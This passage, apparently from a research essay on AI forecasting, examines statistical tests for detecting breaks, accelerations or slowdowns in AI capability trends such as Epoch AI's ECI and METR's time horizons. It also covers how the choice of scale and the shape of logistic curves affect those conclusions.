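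The BIC does not keep false alarms to a fixed rate. On steady series of 11 models, it would favour a break about a fifth of the time. Its penalty grows with the length of the series, so the rate falls on long series, but capability series are short. The Akaike criterion (AIC) has a fixed penalty of 2 per parameter, which is smaller than the BIC's for any series of eight or more points, so it favours a break more often.

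### Spreading the probability over many dates

A Bayesian changepoint model gives a probability for each possible date of a break, rather than a single date, and a range for the new slope. The analyst starts with a probability that a break happened at all and probabilities for its possible dates and sizes, then updates these with the data.

If all seven dates are equally likely beforehand and the BIC is a rough guide to the evidence at each, then a break in the invented series has a 37% chance of being at the sixth model and no more than a 21% chance of being at any other date. An analyst who began with even odds on a break would end up 89% sure of one, and an analyst who began with odds of four to one against would end up 68% sure. The method shows how uncertain the date is, but it can still give a misleading answer on an unlucky series, and with so few points the starting odds matter a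 lot.

### Watching models arrive one at a time

The methods so far look back over a finished series. They do not allow for the false alarms that build up when someone repeats a test at every release. In 1954 Ewan Page devised the cumulative sum chart, or CUSUM, for factory inspectors with the same difficulty. After each new model, the analyst adds up how far scores have fallen short of the old trend:

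C_i = max(0, C_{i−1} + (T_i − y_i)/σ − k)

*T_i* is the score that the old trend predicts, *y_i* is the actual score, and *k* is an allowance, usually 0.5, that stops small shortfalls from building up. The total, *C*, resets to zero if it goes negative. The analyst declares a slowdown when *C* passes a threshold *h*.

The choice of *h* trades false alarms against delay. With seven models a year and noise of 1.5 points, a halving of the ECI's pace from 15 points a year makes each model fall short by another 0.71 standard deviations. With *k* at 0.5, the trade looks like this:

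| Threshold *h* | Average wait for a false alarm if progress is steady | Typical delay if the pace halves |
|---|---|---|
| 1 | 11 models (about 19 months) | 2 models (3 months) |
| 2 | 39 models (over 5 years) | 3 models (5 months) |
| 4 | about 340 models (nearly 50 years) | 4 models (7 months) |

Raising the threshold from 1 to 4 delays detection by about four months and makes false alarms about thirty times rarer. The delay is short because the shortfall grows with every model.

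These delays are shorter than the ten months of the previous section because the chart assumes that the old trend line's slope and level are known. If the analyst has overestimated the old slope by only one point a year, then after about nine months new models will on average fall below the line by more than the allowance, and the chart will eventually give a false alarm. A one-time drop in scores also triggers an alarm. If every model after some date scored 2.5 points below the old line but progress continued at the old rate, *C* would pass 4 after four models, just as it does when the pace halves. A CUSUM alarm is therefore a reason to look closer, and the analyst still has to estimate the new slope.

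### The break of 2024

Most searches for a break in AI progress have found an acceleration, and most of them date it to 2024. Epoch AI looked for a break in the ECI by fitting joined lines. The usual index excludes models from before 2023, so Epoch refitted it with looser rules on missing scores. The refitted index covered 149 models from December 2021 to December 2025, 17 of which had been the best at their release. Epoch tried 5,000 dates between the 10th and 90th percentiles of the period and kept the date that gave the smallest squared error.

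The best-fitting date for the break was 8 April 2024. The frontier rose by 8.3 points a year before it and 15.5 after it. The BIC was 47.0 with the break and 50.4 without, which gives a Bayes factor of 5.7. This is slightly lower than the Bayes factor for the invented steady series. The AIC was also lower with the break, at 43.6 compared with 48.8. To see how far the result depended on particular models, Epoch AI resampled the data with replacement 2,000 times. The line with a break had the lower AIC in 90% of these samples and the lower BIC in about 80%.

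Neither score fully accounts for the search over dates. Epoch AI's figures imply that adding the break removed about 42% of the squared error left by a single line. If progress were steady, and the 17 records were evenly spaced with independent errors, picking the best break date in the middle 80% of the period would produce an improvement that large a little under 5% of the time. That is decent evidence for a break, but much weaker evidence for its size and date. The 90% interval for the speed-up runs from 1.3 to 3.1 times, and the interval for the date runs from March 2023 to August 2024. Epoch AI also warns that scores from before 2023 are very uncertain, and that it did not compare the broken line with smooth exponential growth.

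METR's time horizons show a similar change, though estimates of its date vary. Epoch AI's search put it in October 2024, with a speed-up of 40%. A hobbyist used BIC to compare one-line and two-line fits to the record-setting models in METR's series, and repeated the comparison a few thousand times with a random fifth of the points deleted each time. Two lines generally did better than one. The median break date was late April 2024, and half of the dates fell between February and early May, but one in twenty was at the start of 2023 or earlier. This spread understates the real uncertainty because the samples share four-fifths of their points and so resemble one another.

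A joined pair of lines can also misdate a break that includes a jump. In September 2026 Epoch AI fitted separate lines to reasoning and non-reasoning models, and found that the frontier had risen by 14 points a year for reasoning models and 6 for non-reasoning models. When the first reasoning models came out in September 2024, their line was already 4.7 points above the other, about nine months of progress at the older pace. If the reasoning line is extended backward, it meets the other in early February 2024. A fit that forces the lines to meet can't represent the jump, so it has to start the faster trend before the models that caused it existed. This could explain why the best-fitting date for the ECI is five months before the first reasoning model.

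The agreement between the two series is also weaker evidence than it seems, because both rely heavily on programming tasks, and people choose and build benchmarks partly in response to what current models can do. A measurement quirk could therefore bend both trend lines at once.

### Epoch AI's comparison of eight curves

A better guard against overfitting is to judge each curve by how well it predicts models that were not used to fit it. An extra parameter that only fits noise will usually make these predictions worse. Epoch AI used this method in its April 2026 study, which found the one-off jump and the steeper trend for reasoning models mentioned earlier.

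The study used four measures. The first was the ECI, extended back to March 2022 with an older GPT-3.5 result, and the second was the logarithm of METR's 50% time horizon. Epoch AI built the third from mathematics tests, including FrontierMath and a set of mock olympiad-qualifying problems, using a statistical model much like the ECI's but fitted question by question. It built the fourth from WeirdML V2, which tests models on writing code to solve unusual machine-learning problems.

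The researchers prepared each series in four ways, since the choice of models can create or hide a bend:

- Only models that beat every earlier one at release.
- Every main numbered release from OpenAI, Anthropic and Google DeepMind, whether or not it set a record.
- The best score available on each day, which stays flat between records.
- The same daily series with a straight line drawn from one record to the next, so that more frequent releases do not look like faster progress.

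They then fitted eight curves to each version. In the table, *y* is the measure and *t* is time. The last column follows from the limits that Epoch AI set on each curve.

| Curve | Form | Could it show a slowdown? |
|---|---|---|
| Single line | y = a + bt | No |
| Reasoning split | Separate lines for reasoning and non-reasoning models | Yes |
| Piecewise linear | One line, or two with a break, chosen by BIC | Yes |
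| Log-augmented line | y = a + t(b + c ln t), c ≥ 0 | No |
| Quadratic | y = a + bt + ct², c ≥ 0 | No |
| Power law | y = a + b(t + t₀)^p, p > 1 | No |
| Exponential | y = a + be^(ct), c > 0 | No |
| Hyperbolic | y = a + b/(t₀ − t) | No |

The hyperbolic curve reaches infinity at a finite date. Because METR's series is already logarithmic, the exponential curve implies that doubling times shrink at a steady rate.

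Epoch AI compared the curves using expanding-window cross-validation. For the ECI, it fitted each curve to the data up to June 2024 and measured how far off its predictions were for every later model. It then added one data point, refitted and predicted again, repeating this until it reached the end of the data. The starting dates for the other measures ranged from January 2024 for time horizons to January 2025 for WeirdML, so that each curve had at least four or five points for the first fit. Epoch AI measured the error for the next point and for all points within 3, 6, 9 and 12 months, and chose the six-month error as the main one before comparing the curves.

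Epoch AI checked each ranking by dropping one observation at a time, or a tenth of the days in the daily series. It counted any curve that beat the top-ranked one in at least 5% of these trials among the "best-performing" fits. Epoch AI calls this an approximate technique, not a formal test.

On the ECI, time horizons and mathematics, the reasoning split predicted best, and all three measures gave strong evidence that progress had sped up since 2023. This conclusion held across the four ways of preparing the data. The growth rate is much less certain, because several of the accelerating curves predicted nearly as well on any one measure. The study could not confidently distinguish a jump to a new straight line from a curve that keeps getting steeper, and the two lead to very different forecasts.

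The reasoning split also benefited from hindsight. Cross-validation fits each curve without the later scores, but the researchers already knew that reasoning models had turned out to be different when they gave those models their own line. A forecaster in mid-2024 would not have thought to add one.

WeirdML showed no acceleration, and a single straight line predicted its results best. Epoch AI suggests this is because models get only five attempts to submit working code and no outside tools, and recent training has not concentrated on that kind of work. The other explanation is that the series has only about a year of results from before reasoning models, so the old slope is uncertain and even a real change might not show. Since a single line can predict best for either reason, the result is not evidence that progress on WeirdML stayed steady.

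The three measures that accelerated are all concentrated in programming and mathematics. A computer can check answers in those fields, which makes them well suited to reinforcement learning, a kind of training that rewards a model for correct results. Epoch AI cautions that progress may not have sped up as much on tasks whose answers are harder to check.

### Doubling times that shrink with the starting year

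A common way to show a change of pace without fitting a break is to compute the doubling time from several starting years. METR did this in January 2026 for its old and new task suites (95% intervals in brackets, where METR gives them):

| Models released since | Original suite | Time Horizon 1.1 |
|---|---|---|
| 2019 | 196 days (162–223) | 196 days |
| 2023 | 165 days (129–211) | 131 days (107–161) |
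| 2024 | 109 days | 89 days |

The 2019 figure for the new suite uses old estimates for GPT-2, GPT-3 and GPT-3.5, which METR did not retest. In both columns, a later start gives a shorter doubling time, as an acceleration would. But the models since 2024 appear in all three rows, so the rows are not independent evidence. The doubling times also depend on the start date chosen. On the new suite, GPT-4's horizon was 3.5 minutes in March 2023, and a version from that November reached 3.6. A window that starts in 2024 leaves out that flat stretch, so the fitted line is steeper. METR gives no interval for the 89-day figure, which is based on the fewest models.

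The gap between the columns comes mainly from the new tasks, which METR thinks probably have a slightly different spread of difficulty. A future revision could lengthen the estimated doubling time in the same way, and a reader who compared new figures with old ones would see an apparent slowdown.

Estimates of AI progress in cybersecurity have been similarly revised. The UK's AI Security Institute (AISI), a government body that tests advanced models, measures time horizons on tasks such as finding and exploiting weaknesses in software. In November 2025 it estimated that these were doubling every eight months. AISI's *How fast is autonomous AI cyber capability advancing?* reports that the institute shortened this estimate to 4.7 months in February 2026. The new figure was for tasks that models complete 80% of the time, and it measured growth since the arrival of reasoning models in late 2024.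 The time horizons of two later models, Claude Mythos Preview and GPT-5.5, were well above both trends.

AISI writes that it is "too early to tell" whether those two models began a faster trend. This caution is right, because two points above a line fit a single jump as well as a steeper slope. The two models are also poorly measured because AISI's suite, like METR's, has too few tasks that are hard enough for them. The longest task takes an expert 12 hours, and only six take eight hours or more. Mythos Preview completed all six on every attempt and GPT-5.5 five of them, even though AISI limits how much text each model can process to keep scores measurable. When AISI recalculated the 4.7-month figure leaving out each model in turn, the result stayed between 4.1 and 5.0 months. No single model produced that trend, but this check cannot show whether it will last.

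Lyptus Research applied METR's method to offensive cybersecurity, with ten professional experts and its own human timings. According to The Decoder's *AI offensive cyber capabilities are doubling every six months, safety researchers find*, it found a doubling time of 9.8 months since 2019 and 5.7 months since 2024. Because this separate study also found faster growth in the later period, a general speed-up in 2024 is more believable than it would be from METR's series alone.

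### Has anyone detected a slowdown since 2024?

None of the break searches described above reports a slowdown, but few of them could have found one. Six of Epoch AI's eight curves can only hold steady or accelerate, Ho and colleagues simulated only accelerations, and the usual search allows just one break. Epoch AI acknowledges that its detection method assumes a single date of change, while real changes might be more continuous. If progress sped up in 2024 and slowed in 2026, a fit with one break would mostly find the speedup and average the slowdown into the steeper line. The main exception is fitting S-shaped curves to METR's series, which can represent a slowdown but raises other problems.

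Ramez Naam comes closest to claiming a slowdown from the companies' own data. By September 2026 he had interpreted OpenAI's results on its real research tasks as flat, and his later essay on AI charts makes the same kind of argument for June to October. Four months is a very short period for this purpose, because with the noise and release rate assumed earlier for METR's series, even a complete halt in time horizons would take five models, or ten months, to detect reliably. OpenAI could detect a halt sooner if it has more frequent and less noisy measurements of its own models, which it may. But Naam compares the results with forecasts, and a test for a break needs earlier data from the same series.

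The main evidence on the other side is METR's *Independent Assessment of AI R&D Acceleration at Anthropic in October 2026* (2026), which estimates a 1.9-fold speed-up at Anthropic. Bot Mutiny's *METR Estimates Anthropic Is Improving Its Models About Twice as Fast* (2026) reports that other reasonable choices of analysis gave speed-ups from 1.1 to 2.9 times, a wider range than the statistical interval of 1.5 to 2.8. All of these values are above 1, so none is a slowdown, but the lowest is barely an acceleration. METR gets a lower ratio, 1.4, from all developers' models together, and suggests two possible explanations: Anthropic's earlier scores may have been too low, or its models may be less tuned to benchmarks than its rivals' are.

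Outsiders cannot check much of this because, as METR discloses, Anthropic redacted most of the evidence METR found most informative. According to thezvi, the single jump that could explain the public scores came at the release of Mythos. The report also doesn't address Naam's claim directly, and both could be right, because he wrote about OpenAI's research tasks and METR measured Anthropic's benchmark scores.

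Epoch AI's 13 reasoning-era records allow a direct test of the best-known claim of a slowdown, which followed GPT-5's release in August 2025. The claim fixes the date in advance, so the simple test applies. Two lines fitted to the records and joined at GPT-5's release rise by 12.6 points a year before it and 15.7 after it. The 95% interval for the change runs from a loss of 2.2 points a year to a gain of 8.3. These data rule out a halving of the pace, which would have been a loss of 6.3, but they do not rule out a slowdown of about a sixth.

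A search over all dates finds the best break at GPT-5 Pro, in October 2025, where the trend also speeds up, from 12.5 to 17.0 points a year. METR dates Anthropic's acceleration from the same month. The p-value is 0.07 before correcting for the search over dates. With that correction, steady progress would produce a break this strong roughly a fifth to a quarter of the time, so the public records fit a steady trend nearly as well as they fit an acceleration. They also end in June 2026, so they can't be used to detect a change that summer. In November Epoch AI's *Our latest work* announced a new Bayesian version of the index, with better-justified error estimates and direct comparisons between models. Later tests could use it to account for the errors that models share, which all the calculations above treat as independent.

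## Does a slowdown depend on the scale of measurement?

The tests in the previous section all treat steady progress as a straight line, measured in ECI points for one series and in doublings of the time horizon for the other. A different scale can make a steady series speed up or slow down, even when the test results are the same.

### One set of scores on three axes

Suppose five models come out six months apart and score 4, 9, 16, 25 and 36 on a test with no upper limit. An analyst could plot those scores directly, or plot their square roots or their logarithms:

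| Model | Score | Gain | Square root | Gain | Logarithm (base 2) | Gain |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| A | 4 | | 2 | | 2.00 | |
| B | 9 | 5 | 3 | 1 | 3.17 | 1.17 |
| C | 16 | 7 | 4 | 1 | 4.00 | 0.83 |
| D | 25 | 9 | 5 | 1 | 4.64 | 0.64 |
| E | 36 | 11 | 6 | 1 | 5.17 | 0.53 |

Progress speeds up in the raw scores, holds steady in their square roots and slows down in their logarithms. The models rank in the same order on all three scales, because square roots and logarithms both rise whenever the score rises. If the scores were time horizons in hours, each release would add more hours than the last, but each doubling would take longer than the one before.

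The same thing can happen to any smoothly rising trend. Let *x*(*t*) be the score at time *t*, and let *f* be an increasing function that relabels the axis. The curvature of the relabelled series is

f″(x) × (dx/dt)² + f′(x) × d²x/dt²

The term containing d²*x*/d*t*² has the same sign as the original bend. The term containing *f*″ comes only from the relabelling, and a suitable *f* can make it cancel or outweigh the bend. In the extreme case, an analyst could relabel every score with the date on which the trend reached it, which would turn any rising trend into a straight line.

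### The ECI and time horizons as the same picture

The ECI rises roughly in a straight line and time horizons rise exponentially, so their charts give very different impressions of AI progress. Ho and colleagues checked how closely the two are related. They took the models in METR's data, used about 60% of them to fit a straight line between capability *C* (on the ECI's original scale) and the logarithm of the time horizon, and kept the rest to validate it. The result was

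time horizon = exp(3.69 C − 4.58)

The fit had an R² of 0.85, meaning that capability accounts for 85% of the variance in the logarithm of the horizon. The formula appears to give minutes. For GPT-4, with *C* at 1.60, it gives 3.8 minutes, and METR's estimate is 3.5. For GPT-5, at 2.65, it gives about three hours, which lies between METR's old and new estimates. Each doubling of the horizon takes 0.19 units of capability. At the 0.55 units a year that Ho and colleagues measured, horizons would double about every four months. (The main text of the paper says five months, but the calculation in its footnote gives four.)

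Epoch AI writes that a doubling corresponded to roughly 5 ECI points, on the current scale, when the index launched. At that rate, 14 points a year is about 2.8 doublings a year, which matches METR's estimate for models since 2023. The straight line and the steep curve could therefore describe the same progress.

The formula predicts a model's horizon from its ECI fairly well, and better than most single benchmarks do. Among the 18 benchmarks with enough shared models to test, the median R² was 0.62. But any two measures that rise over time will be correlated, so part of the 0.85 arises only because newer models score higher on both. The formula also can't show whether equal steps in ECI points or in hours are equal amounts of progress, since it would fit just as well in either case.

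The number of ECI points that corresponds to one doubling of METR's time horizon also isn't fixed. If ECI rises 15 points a year, a doubling corresponds to 4.5 points on METR's original task suite, where the time horizon has doubled every 109 days since 2024, and to 3.7 points on the new suite, where it doubles every 89 days. The same ECI gain therefore corresponds to more doublings after METR changed the tasks.

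### The argument that no axis is right

Lewis argues that claims about the pace of AI progress need an interval scale, on which each unit always represents the same amount of improvement, just as a degree Celsius always represents the same amount of warming. A measure without this property can still rank models. Someone who scores 6 out of 10 on a mathematics test is probably better at mathematics than someone who scores 4, but that doesn't mean they are 50% better.

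Epoch AI describes the ECI as a linear scale on which, in theory, a gain from 100 to 110 should be as "impressive" as one from 140 to 150. Lewis replies that the size of a unit comes from the formula Epoch AI chose. On a benchmark with a steepness of 1, the logistic curve makes a rise from 27% to 50% worth one unit of capability and a rise from 50% to 88% worth two. If scores rose in a straight line with capability instead, the second rise would be worth only about 1.7 times the first. Ho and colleagues found that a straight line that stops at 0% and 100% fitted their data as well as the logistic curve did, with an R² of 0.868 against 0.864.

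Lewis concedes that this choice has little effect on the broad trend. He is more concerned that the index assumes every benchmark has a curve of the same shape, differing only in difficulty and steepness. Without that assumption, the scores determine only the order of the models, and any stretching of the scale that preserves the order fits the scores equally well.

People's impressions of models don't support treating equal steps on the scale as equal gains in capability either. When Ho and colleagues included older models, the gain from GPT-4 to GPT-5 was about 1.6 times the gain from GPT-3 to GPT-4, though many people had found it less impressive. They suggest that the many releases between GPT-4 and GPT-5 made the gain less noticeable, or that the sparse early data are unreliable. Lewis thinks the mismatch arises because the intervals come from the statistical model's assumptions.

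Time horizons have a true zero and meaningful ratios, but Lewis doubts that equal numbers of hours represent equal amounts of capability. METR estimates horizons of 293 minutes for Claude Opus 4.5 and 719 minutes for Opus 4.6. If hours measured capability directly, the step between the two models would be larger than all the progress up to Opus 4.5. Lewis suggests that horizons may grow exponentially because the time people need grows exponentially as tasks get harder for them. A child can take weeks to learn something that a mathematician does in a minute, but few people would say that the mathematician is ten thousand times better at mathematics. Lewis supports his suggestion with research showing that human response times are usually spread evenly around their average on a logarithmic scale, and with the close relationship between horizons and raw scores. Each 6-point rise in the share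 of METR's tasks that a model completes corresponds to about one doubling of its horizon.

### Could the 2024 acceleration come from the tests?

Both series speed up in 2024, and *METR Time Horizons* uses the ECI's acceleration as a check on METR's. But Lewis describes how the tests could have produced both accelerations. From 2024 onwards, developers released many new benchmarks in mathematics, coding and multi-step reasoning, the skills that reasoning models are best at. He calculates that benchmarks from that period are about 1.5 times as steep as older ones, so the same gain in capability raises their scores further. METR's suite has a similar break between its short software tasks and the multi-step HCAST tasks. Raising the success rate per step from 90% to 95% raises the success rate on a ten-step task from 35% to 60%. The share of tasks that models complete starts to climb faster at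 about 25%, where the short tasks run out.

Some other results fit this explanation. WeirdML, which showed no acceleration, is a single benchmark with a shallower curve. Epoch AI's mathematics index includes only one test from before 2024, and that test is 30% to 40% less steep than the newer ones. A difference in steepness between short and long tasks could also explain why Opus 4.6's horizon fell when METR counted all its short tasks as solved.

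Lewis calls this evidence far from conclusive, since it would look the same if models had really accelerated while the benchmarks became steeper. There are also reasons to doubt that steeper benchmarks account for the whole change. The ECI estimates each benchmark's steepness separately, so steeper tests don't by themselves inflate the capability estimates. To do that, the benchmarks must also favour the newer models' particular strengths or depart from the assumed curve. For time horizons, a stronger candidate explanation is Nguyen and Fithian's finding that tasks of 2 to 30 minutes are about equally hard for AI. A small gain in ability would move a model's horizon through that range quickly, and the leading models passed through it between GPT-4 in March 2023 and o3 in April 2025. But if this were the explanation, growth should have slowed again once they were past it. From o3 to Opus 4.6,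 horizons still doubled about every four months, much faster than the average of 196 days since 2019, even when Opus 4.6 is measured only on private tasks.

### Replies to the essay

One commenter on the essay wrote that "basically everyone who works on the metrics" agrees with Lewis. Another pointed out that a straight line on the ECI and exponential growth in horizons are the same trend in different units, as Lewis says. That removes the apparent conflict between the charts, but it doesn't show which units are proportional to capability. A reader on LessWrong proposed taking the logarithm of the horizon, just as chess ratings take the logarithm of a player's odds of winning. Lewis answered that a logarithm makes the chart easier to read but doesn't show whether capability grows with the horizon or with its logarithm.

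Other replies defended the measures. One reader argued that models' scores on different tests rise together, much as people's do, which partly validates the idea of general capability. The reader cites a correlation of 0.85 between the ECI and horizons, but 0.85 is the R², so the correlation is about 0.92. Lewis accepts this as evidence that some models are more capable than others, but not of how much more capable they are.

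In a more practical reply, someone asked for an important measure on which AI was not improving at a stable or growing rate. If none exists, the exact shape of the curve may not matter for most decisions. One reader offered writing quality as a counterexample, arguing that grammar and vocabulary have improved but the writing has not. Asking for such a measure works well against a claim that progress has stopped, but is less helpful for a claim that progress has slowed by a third, which depends on the size of the gains.

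One commenter noted that even temperature took scientists a long time to learn to measure. Thermometers based on different physical effects agree only at the points where their makers calibrate them to agree, and a rise from 290 to 300 kelvin may matter more to a chemist than an increase of about 3% suggests. The commenter recommends picking a concrete outcome and testing which measurements predict it.

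### What no relabelling can change

Rescaling the scores with any increasing function keeps the models in the same order, so the same models set records on the same dates. The number of months one company takes to match a level another has already reached also stays the same. If one company's models took six months to climb between two scores and another's took twelve, the first company was twice as fast over that range on every such scale.

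A jump is still a jump after the scale is relabelled, although its size in units changes. A sharp change of slope also remains if the relabelling is smooth, because the relabelling multiplies the slopes just before and just after the break by the same factor, *f*′(*x*), which leaves their ratio unchanged. For example, if the pace halves overnight when measured in points, it also halves when measured in hours or doublings.

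Soon after a sharp break, the scales can disagree again. Suppose horizons go from doubling three times a year to doubling 1.5 times a year. The number of hours gained per month halves at once, then grows with the horizon and returns to its old value after eight months. A chart in hours would show a temporary slowdown, while a chart in doublings would show a lasting one. Break tests estimate slopes over months or years, so even their estimates of a sharp break depend somewhat on the scale. A gradual bend has no single moment at which the scales must agree, so whether it looks like a speedup or a slowdown can depend entirely on the axis.

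A sharp break in a trend is robust only if the measuring scale has no break of its own, which Lewis disputes for 2024. Because a break in the scale happens at a particular level and a change in the pace of AI research happens at a particular date, analysts could tell them apart by looking at companies that reached the same level a year later. If their trends also bend at that level, the scale is probably responsible, though late adoption of the same training methods could produce a similar pattern.

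Changing benchmarks can change the order of models as well as the spacing between them. Todd reports in *Are the last 3 months the start of an AI acceleration?* that outside estimates put Claude Mythos on trend on Epoch AI's index, but on Anthropic's version it looked like six months of progress in two. His best guess is that Anthropic's index includes more coding and agentic tasks, while Epoch AI's depends more on mathematics at the high end.

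### Stretching the axis stretches the noise

Relabelling an axis also changes the error in each score, roughly in proportion to the slope of the relabelling at that score. *WeirdML Time Horizons*, which applies METR's approach to the WeirdML benchmark, gives a time horizon of 24 minutes for GPT-4, with a 95% interval from 4 to 51, and 37.7 hours for Opus 4.6, with an interval from 21.6 to 62.4. The interval for Opus 4.6 is about 50 times as wide as GPT-4's in hours, but GPT-4's estimate is less certain in ratios, because the top of its interval is nearly 13 times the bottom, compared with about three times for Opus 4.6.

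Taking the logarithm shrinks the errors and the shortfall by the same factor, so the smaller errors do not make a slowdown easier to detect. The logarithm does make ordinary methods safer, because the formula for the detection delay assumes similar noise for every model. That is roughly true of METR's horizons in doublings but badly wrong in hours. A least-squares line fitted in hours would depend almost entirely on the newest few models. The choice of scale also affects attempts to fit S-curves to horizons.

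Measuring in hours also biases averages upward. If an estimate has an error of half a doubling, equally likely to be high or low on a logarithmic scale, its average in hours is about 6% above the true value. For an error of 0.95 doublings, like the one implied for Opus 4.6, the bias is about 24%. Because the newest models have the largest errors, a chart in hours exaggerates recent growth.

### Is any scale natural?

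In *AI benchmarking has a Y-axis problem*, Vaintrob is wary of drawing conclusions from the shape of most benchmark curves. On FrontierMath, for example, mastering one skill might let a model solve 60 more problems and raise its score by 20 points. She doubts that combining benchmarks solves this problem, because 20 benchmarks that show the same trend might amount to only three independent pieces of evidence. She is more comfortable with measures that estimate a real quantity, such as METR's time horizons, the profits of AI agents, or the time people save by using AI.

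A commenter on *Introducing the Epoch Capabilities Index (ECI)* argues that if progress is linear, the ECI is much more likely to show it than the logarithm of the time horizon, because the ECI draws on more data of more kinds. That is a good reason to expect less noise from the ECI, but more data doesn't determine how large a unit on the scale should be.

Human working time has a clearer meaning, since employers pay for labour by the hour, but the length of a task depends on who does it. Lewis notes that METR's own engineers were about ten times faster than its hired professionals on tasks taken from METR's code. According to *WeirdML Time Horizons*, METR times experienced contractors, who could use AI help on some tasks, whereas WeirdML's estimates are for a median AI researcher without AI help. Such differences bend the trend only if they change the lengths of some tasks by a larger factor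 than others, for instance if familiarity with a project saves proportionally more time on long tasks.

Even if hours are the right unit, equal doublings need not be equal progress. A system that could do any task a person can do would arguably have an infinite horizon, so steady progress towards such a system would eventually produce shorter and shorter doubling times. On this view, a constant doubling time could be a slowdown. If every doubling took 8% less time than the last, the horizon would become infinite in 12.5 times the length of the first doubling. *AGI both does and doesn't have an infinite time horizon* tested the assumption that doublings get easier in a forecasting model that uses METR's trend. Changing the model's setting from 0.92, which makes each doubling easier than the last, to 1, which keeps them equally hard, moved its date for superintelligence from July 2034 to after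 2045.

Lewis considers money the least bad measure. What customers will pay for a better model shows how much the improvement is worth to them. But revenue is a poor measure of a model's capability, because it also depends on prices, competition and how quickly businesses adopt new tools. During 2025 and 2026, time horizons rose from about one hour to about five, while METR's estimates of AI's effect on software engineers' productivity went from a 20% loss to a 20% gain, with many caveats. Revenue also cannot keep growing exponentially, so its growth will have to slow whether or not progress in the models does. One commenter on the essay calculated that, if Anthropic's trend continued, its revenue would match the size of the rest of the world economy in about three years.

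Working time and money are useful scales for questions that are already about them, such as when AI will be able to do a week-long software project or how much companies will spend on AI. We can use METR's data to test whether time horizons are doubling more slowly without settling whether doublings measure intelligence. The broader claim that progress in AI capability is slowing also requires an argument that equal steps on the chosen scale are equal steps in capability. Without that argument, the best evidence would be a sharp slowdown that appears on several scales built in different ways.

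## Why can an exponential and a logistic curve not be told apart before the inflection point?

When people predict that AI progress will level off, they usually have a logistic curve in mind, an S-shaped curve that starts almost exponentially and flattens at a ceiling. S-curves are also the most widely used growth curves in technology forecasting, according to *Quantitative Technology Forecasting* (2024), a review of trend extrapolation methods. Nothing can grow exponentially forever, so it is reasonable to expect an S-curve eventually, but the early part of the curve contains almost no information about when the growth will end or at what level.

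### How far apart the two curves are

An exponential grows at a rate proportional to its size, so *y*′ = *ky*. The logistic curve adds a damping factor:

y′ = k y (1 − y/L)

In an epidemic, *y* could be the number of people infected so far and *L* the number who could ever catch the disease. While *y* is small, nearly everyone an infected person meets is still healthy, and the factor in brackets is close to 1. Once half the population has caught the disease, only half of those meetings can spread it, so the growth rate has halved.

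The equation is easiest to solve through the ratio *u* = *y*/(*L* − *y*). Differentiating *u* gives *Ly*′/(*L* − *y*)², and substituting the equation for *y*′ reduces this to *ku*. The ratio therefore grows exponentially without any damping, as *u* = e^(k(t − t₀)), where *t₀* is the date at which *y* reaches half of *L*. Solving for *y* gives

y = L / (1 + e^(−k(t − t₀)))

The logistic curve rises fastest at its inflection point, *t₀*, because *y*(1 − *y*/*L*) is largest when *y* is half of *L*. Long before *t₀*, *u* is tiny and *y* is almost exactly *Le*^(k(t − t₀)), an exponential with a doubling time of ln 2/*k*. The logistic curve is this exponential multiplied by 1/(1 + *u*), so it lies below the exponential by a fraction *u*/(1 + *u*). At any date, that fraction equals *y*/*L*, the share of the ceiling reached so far.

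| Time from the inflection point, in original doubling times | Share of ceiling reached, and gap below the exponential | Gap in doublings |
|---|---|---|
| 3 before | 11% | 0.17 |
| 2 before | 20% | 0.32 |
| 1 before | 33% | 0.58 |
| 0 | 50% | 1.0 |
| 1 after | 67% | 1.6 |
| 2 after | 80% | 2.3 |
| 3 after | 89% | 3.2 |

If time horizons followed a logistic curve with an initial doubling time of four months, a year before the inflection point they would be only 11% lower than if they had no ceiling.

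### What measurement error hides

METR's intervals usually extend about a factor of two, or one doubling, in each direction. If progress were logistic, a single model measured three doubling times before the inflection point would be 0.17 doublings below the exponential, far inside that margin. A model measured at the inflection point would be one doubling below, at the edge of the margin.

A series of models contains more information than one, but the analyst has to estimate the original exponential from the same data. Suppose that horizons start out doubling every four months, that METR measures six models a year with a standard error of half a doubling, and that the data cover the two years up to the inflection point. A straight line fitted to those 13 points on a logarithmic axis is less steep because of the bend, so its doubling time is 17% longer than the original one. The last model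 is 50% below the original exponential but only 16% below the fitted line, and no other model is more than about 11% away from the fitted line.

This refitting removes most of the evidence. An analyst who knew the original exponential exactly would detect the shortfall 92% of the time, with a 5% chance of a false alarm. An analyst who has to fit the line would detect the bend only 22% of the time, even with a test designed for a curve of exactly this shape. That analyst's chance of detection rises to 45% four months after the inflection point, 77% after eight months and 96% after a year, when the horizon would have reached 89% of its ceiling.

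If METR measured each model's horizon with a standard error of 10%, much smaller than its actual errors, the same 13 models would reveal the bend by the inflection point 94% of the time. This agrees with an older rule of thumb from *Determination of the Uncertainties in S-Curve Logistic Fits*, in which Debecker and Modis fitted logistic curves to some 35,000 simulated data sets. They concluded that data covering at least half of the curve, with each point accurate to better than 10%, determine the ceiling to within 20%, at 90% confidence.

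### Why early data cannot determine the ceiling

*Sigmoids behaving badly* (Sandberg, Armstrong and colleagues, 2021) explains that the early part of a sigmoid, or S-shaped curve, depends mainly on the growth rate *k*, so early data contain very little information about the ceiling *L*. After the inflection point, the data become informative about *L* and much less so about *k*.

The formulas in *Parameter estimation and uncertainty quantification using information geometry* make it possible to put numbers on this. If the starting value is fixed, raising the ceiling by 1% raises the curve by roughly *y*/*L* percent, and raising the growth rate by 1% raises the curve by *kt*(1 − *y*/*L*) percent, where *t* is the time since the start. For a curve that starts six doubling times before its inflection point, the effects are:

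| Time from the inflection point | Effect of a 1% higher growth rate | Effect of a 1% higher ceiling |
|---|---|---|
| 3 doubling times before | +1.8% | +0.10% |
| At the inflection point | +2.1% | +0.49% |
| 3 doubling times after | +0.69% | +0.89% |
| 6 doubling times after | +0.13% | +0.98% |

Three doubling times before the inflection point, the growth rate affects the data about 19 times as strongly as the ceiling does, so a small error in the estimated growth rate can offset a large error in the ceiling.

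Statisticians call a quantity identifiable if enough data could determine it, and they distinguish identifiability in principle from identifiability in practice. According to *A comparative study of simulation-based inference methods for epidemic models*, a model's parameters are structurally identifiable if, with perfect and unlimited data, no two different sets of values produce the same output. The logistic ceiling meets this standard because three exact points determine all three parameters of the curve, but it is not identifiable in practice from real data early in the curve.

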